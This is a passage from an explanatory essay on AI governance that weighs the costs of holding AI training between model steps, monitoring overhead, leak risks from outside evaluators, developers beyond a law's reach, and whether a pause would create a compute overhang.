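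The accord also binds nobody in China. In the same month, the US government announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. Such a channel could spread lessons quickly, much as published accident reports do in aviation, but it can't stop a training run. A treaty that could stop one would need each side to check the other. Governments can count chips and see large data centres from space, but they can't tell from outside whether a model has passed its tests. An international limit would therefore probably have to start with computing power, even though it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

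### What slower steps cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback, and it accumulates. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to build each step and then holds for six. It moves at 57% of its earlier speed, and by the tenth step it is 60 weeks behind. If that step would have led to a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year, the delay means about 11,500 more deaths.

Judged by expected deaths alone, this would still be worthwhile if the holds lowered the chance of human extinction by about one and a half in a million. A threshold that low would justify almost any precaution, including useless ones, even though time spent testing the wrong thing leads to just as many deaths.

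The losses may be smaller than the example suggests, because a hold on training the next model doesn't take the current one away. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take years to make full use of a new technology, hospitals and laboratories would still have plenty to gain from the models they already had. The losses would be greater for developers and for uses that need the very best model, which may include some medical research.

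Safety work also uses computing power. OpenAI has estimated the overhead of monitoring at about 20%. If a training run needs 20% more computing, a run that would have taken 100 days takes 120 on the same chips. A developer whose computing power quadruples every year would make up the difference in about seven weeks. Developers have accepted delays of that length for other reasons, so this one looks bearable, at least for a company that isn't in a close race with a rival.

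Using outside evaluators also creates a risk that a developer's methods will be leaked or stolen. Evaluators may work with several developers, and Anthropic withholds some details of model architecture from METR because it fears leaks. A leaked or stolen method would help the developers who hadn't agreed to slow down.

Developers outside a law's reach are the hardest problem for any binding rule. A law can cover foreign companies that want to sell in its market, as the European one does, but it can't reach a government laboratory or a developer that sells nothing there. Careful developers might then lose their lead to careless ones. That risk is a good reason for wide agreements and for holds modest enough that a leader can observe them and stay ahead. It is a weaker reason to have no rule at all, because developers in the same country are each other's closest rivals, and a national law can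 bind all of them at once.

### Would a pause make the next jump bigger?

Some people oppose pauses because they worry about large steps. If developers stop training larger models while chips get cheaper and methods improve, unused capacity builds up, and somebody can use all of it in one run when the pause ends. OpenAI relied on a version of this overhang objection in 2023, when it said that building AGI sooner would probably mean a slower takeoff because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

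The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose that cheaper chips, new data centres and better methods together quadruple the effective computing power available each year. After a six-week hold, a developer would have about 17% more than it would have used without the hold, which is a small addition to one step. After a year it would have four times as much, and after two years sixteen times. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to short hold points between models, but a strong one to a long moratorium that simply expires.

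The usual reply is that nobody has to use the whole overhang at once. After a two-year pause, a rule that allowed only a doubling at each step would split the sixteenfold jump into four steps, with tests after each. The pause might also slow the build-up, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use. Researchers might also find fewer new methods if the pause limited their large experiments.

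This answers the claim that a pause must end in a leap, but somebody still has to enforce the smaller steps when developers would gain most from breaking the rule. With six-week holds, the four doublings would take 24 weeks, not counting training time, compared with two years at the pace before the pause. Developers would therefore have far less time to learn from each one. If regulators insisted on the old pace of one doubling every six months, the gap between what developers had and what they were allowed to use would never close.

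The number of developers to watch would also grow. Under the same assumptions, after two years a company with a sixteenth of the leaders' budget could train a model as strong as the one the leaders had stopped at. A regulator that began by inspecting five companies might eventually have to inspect fifty.
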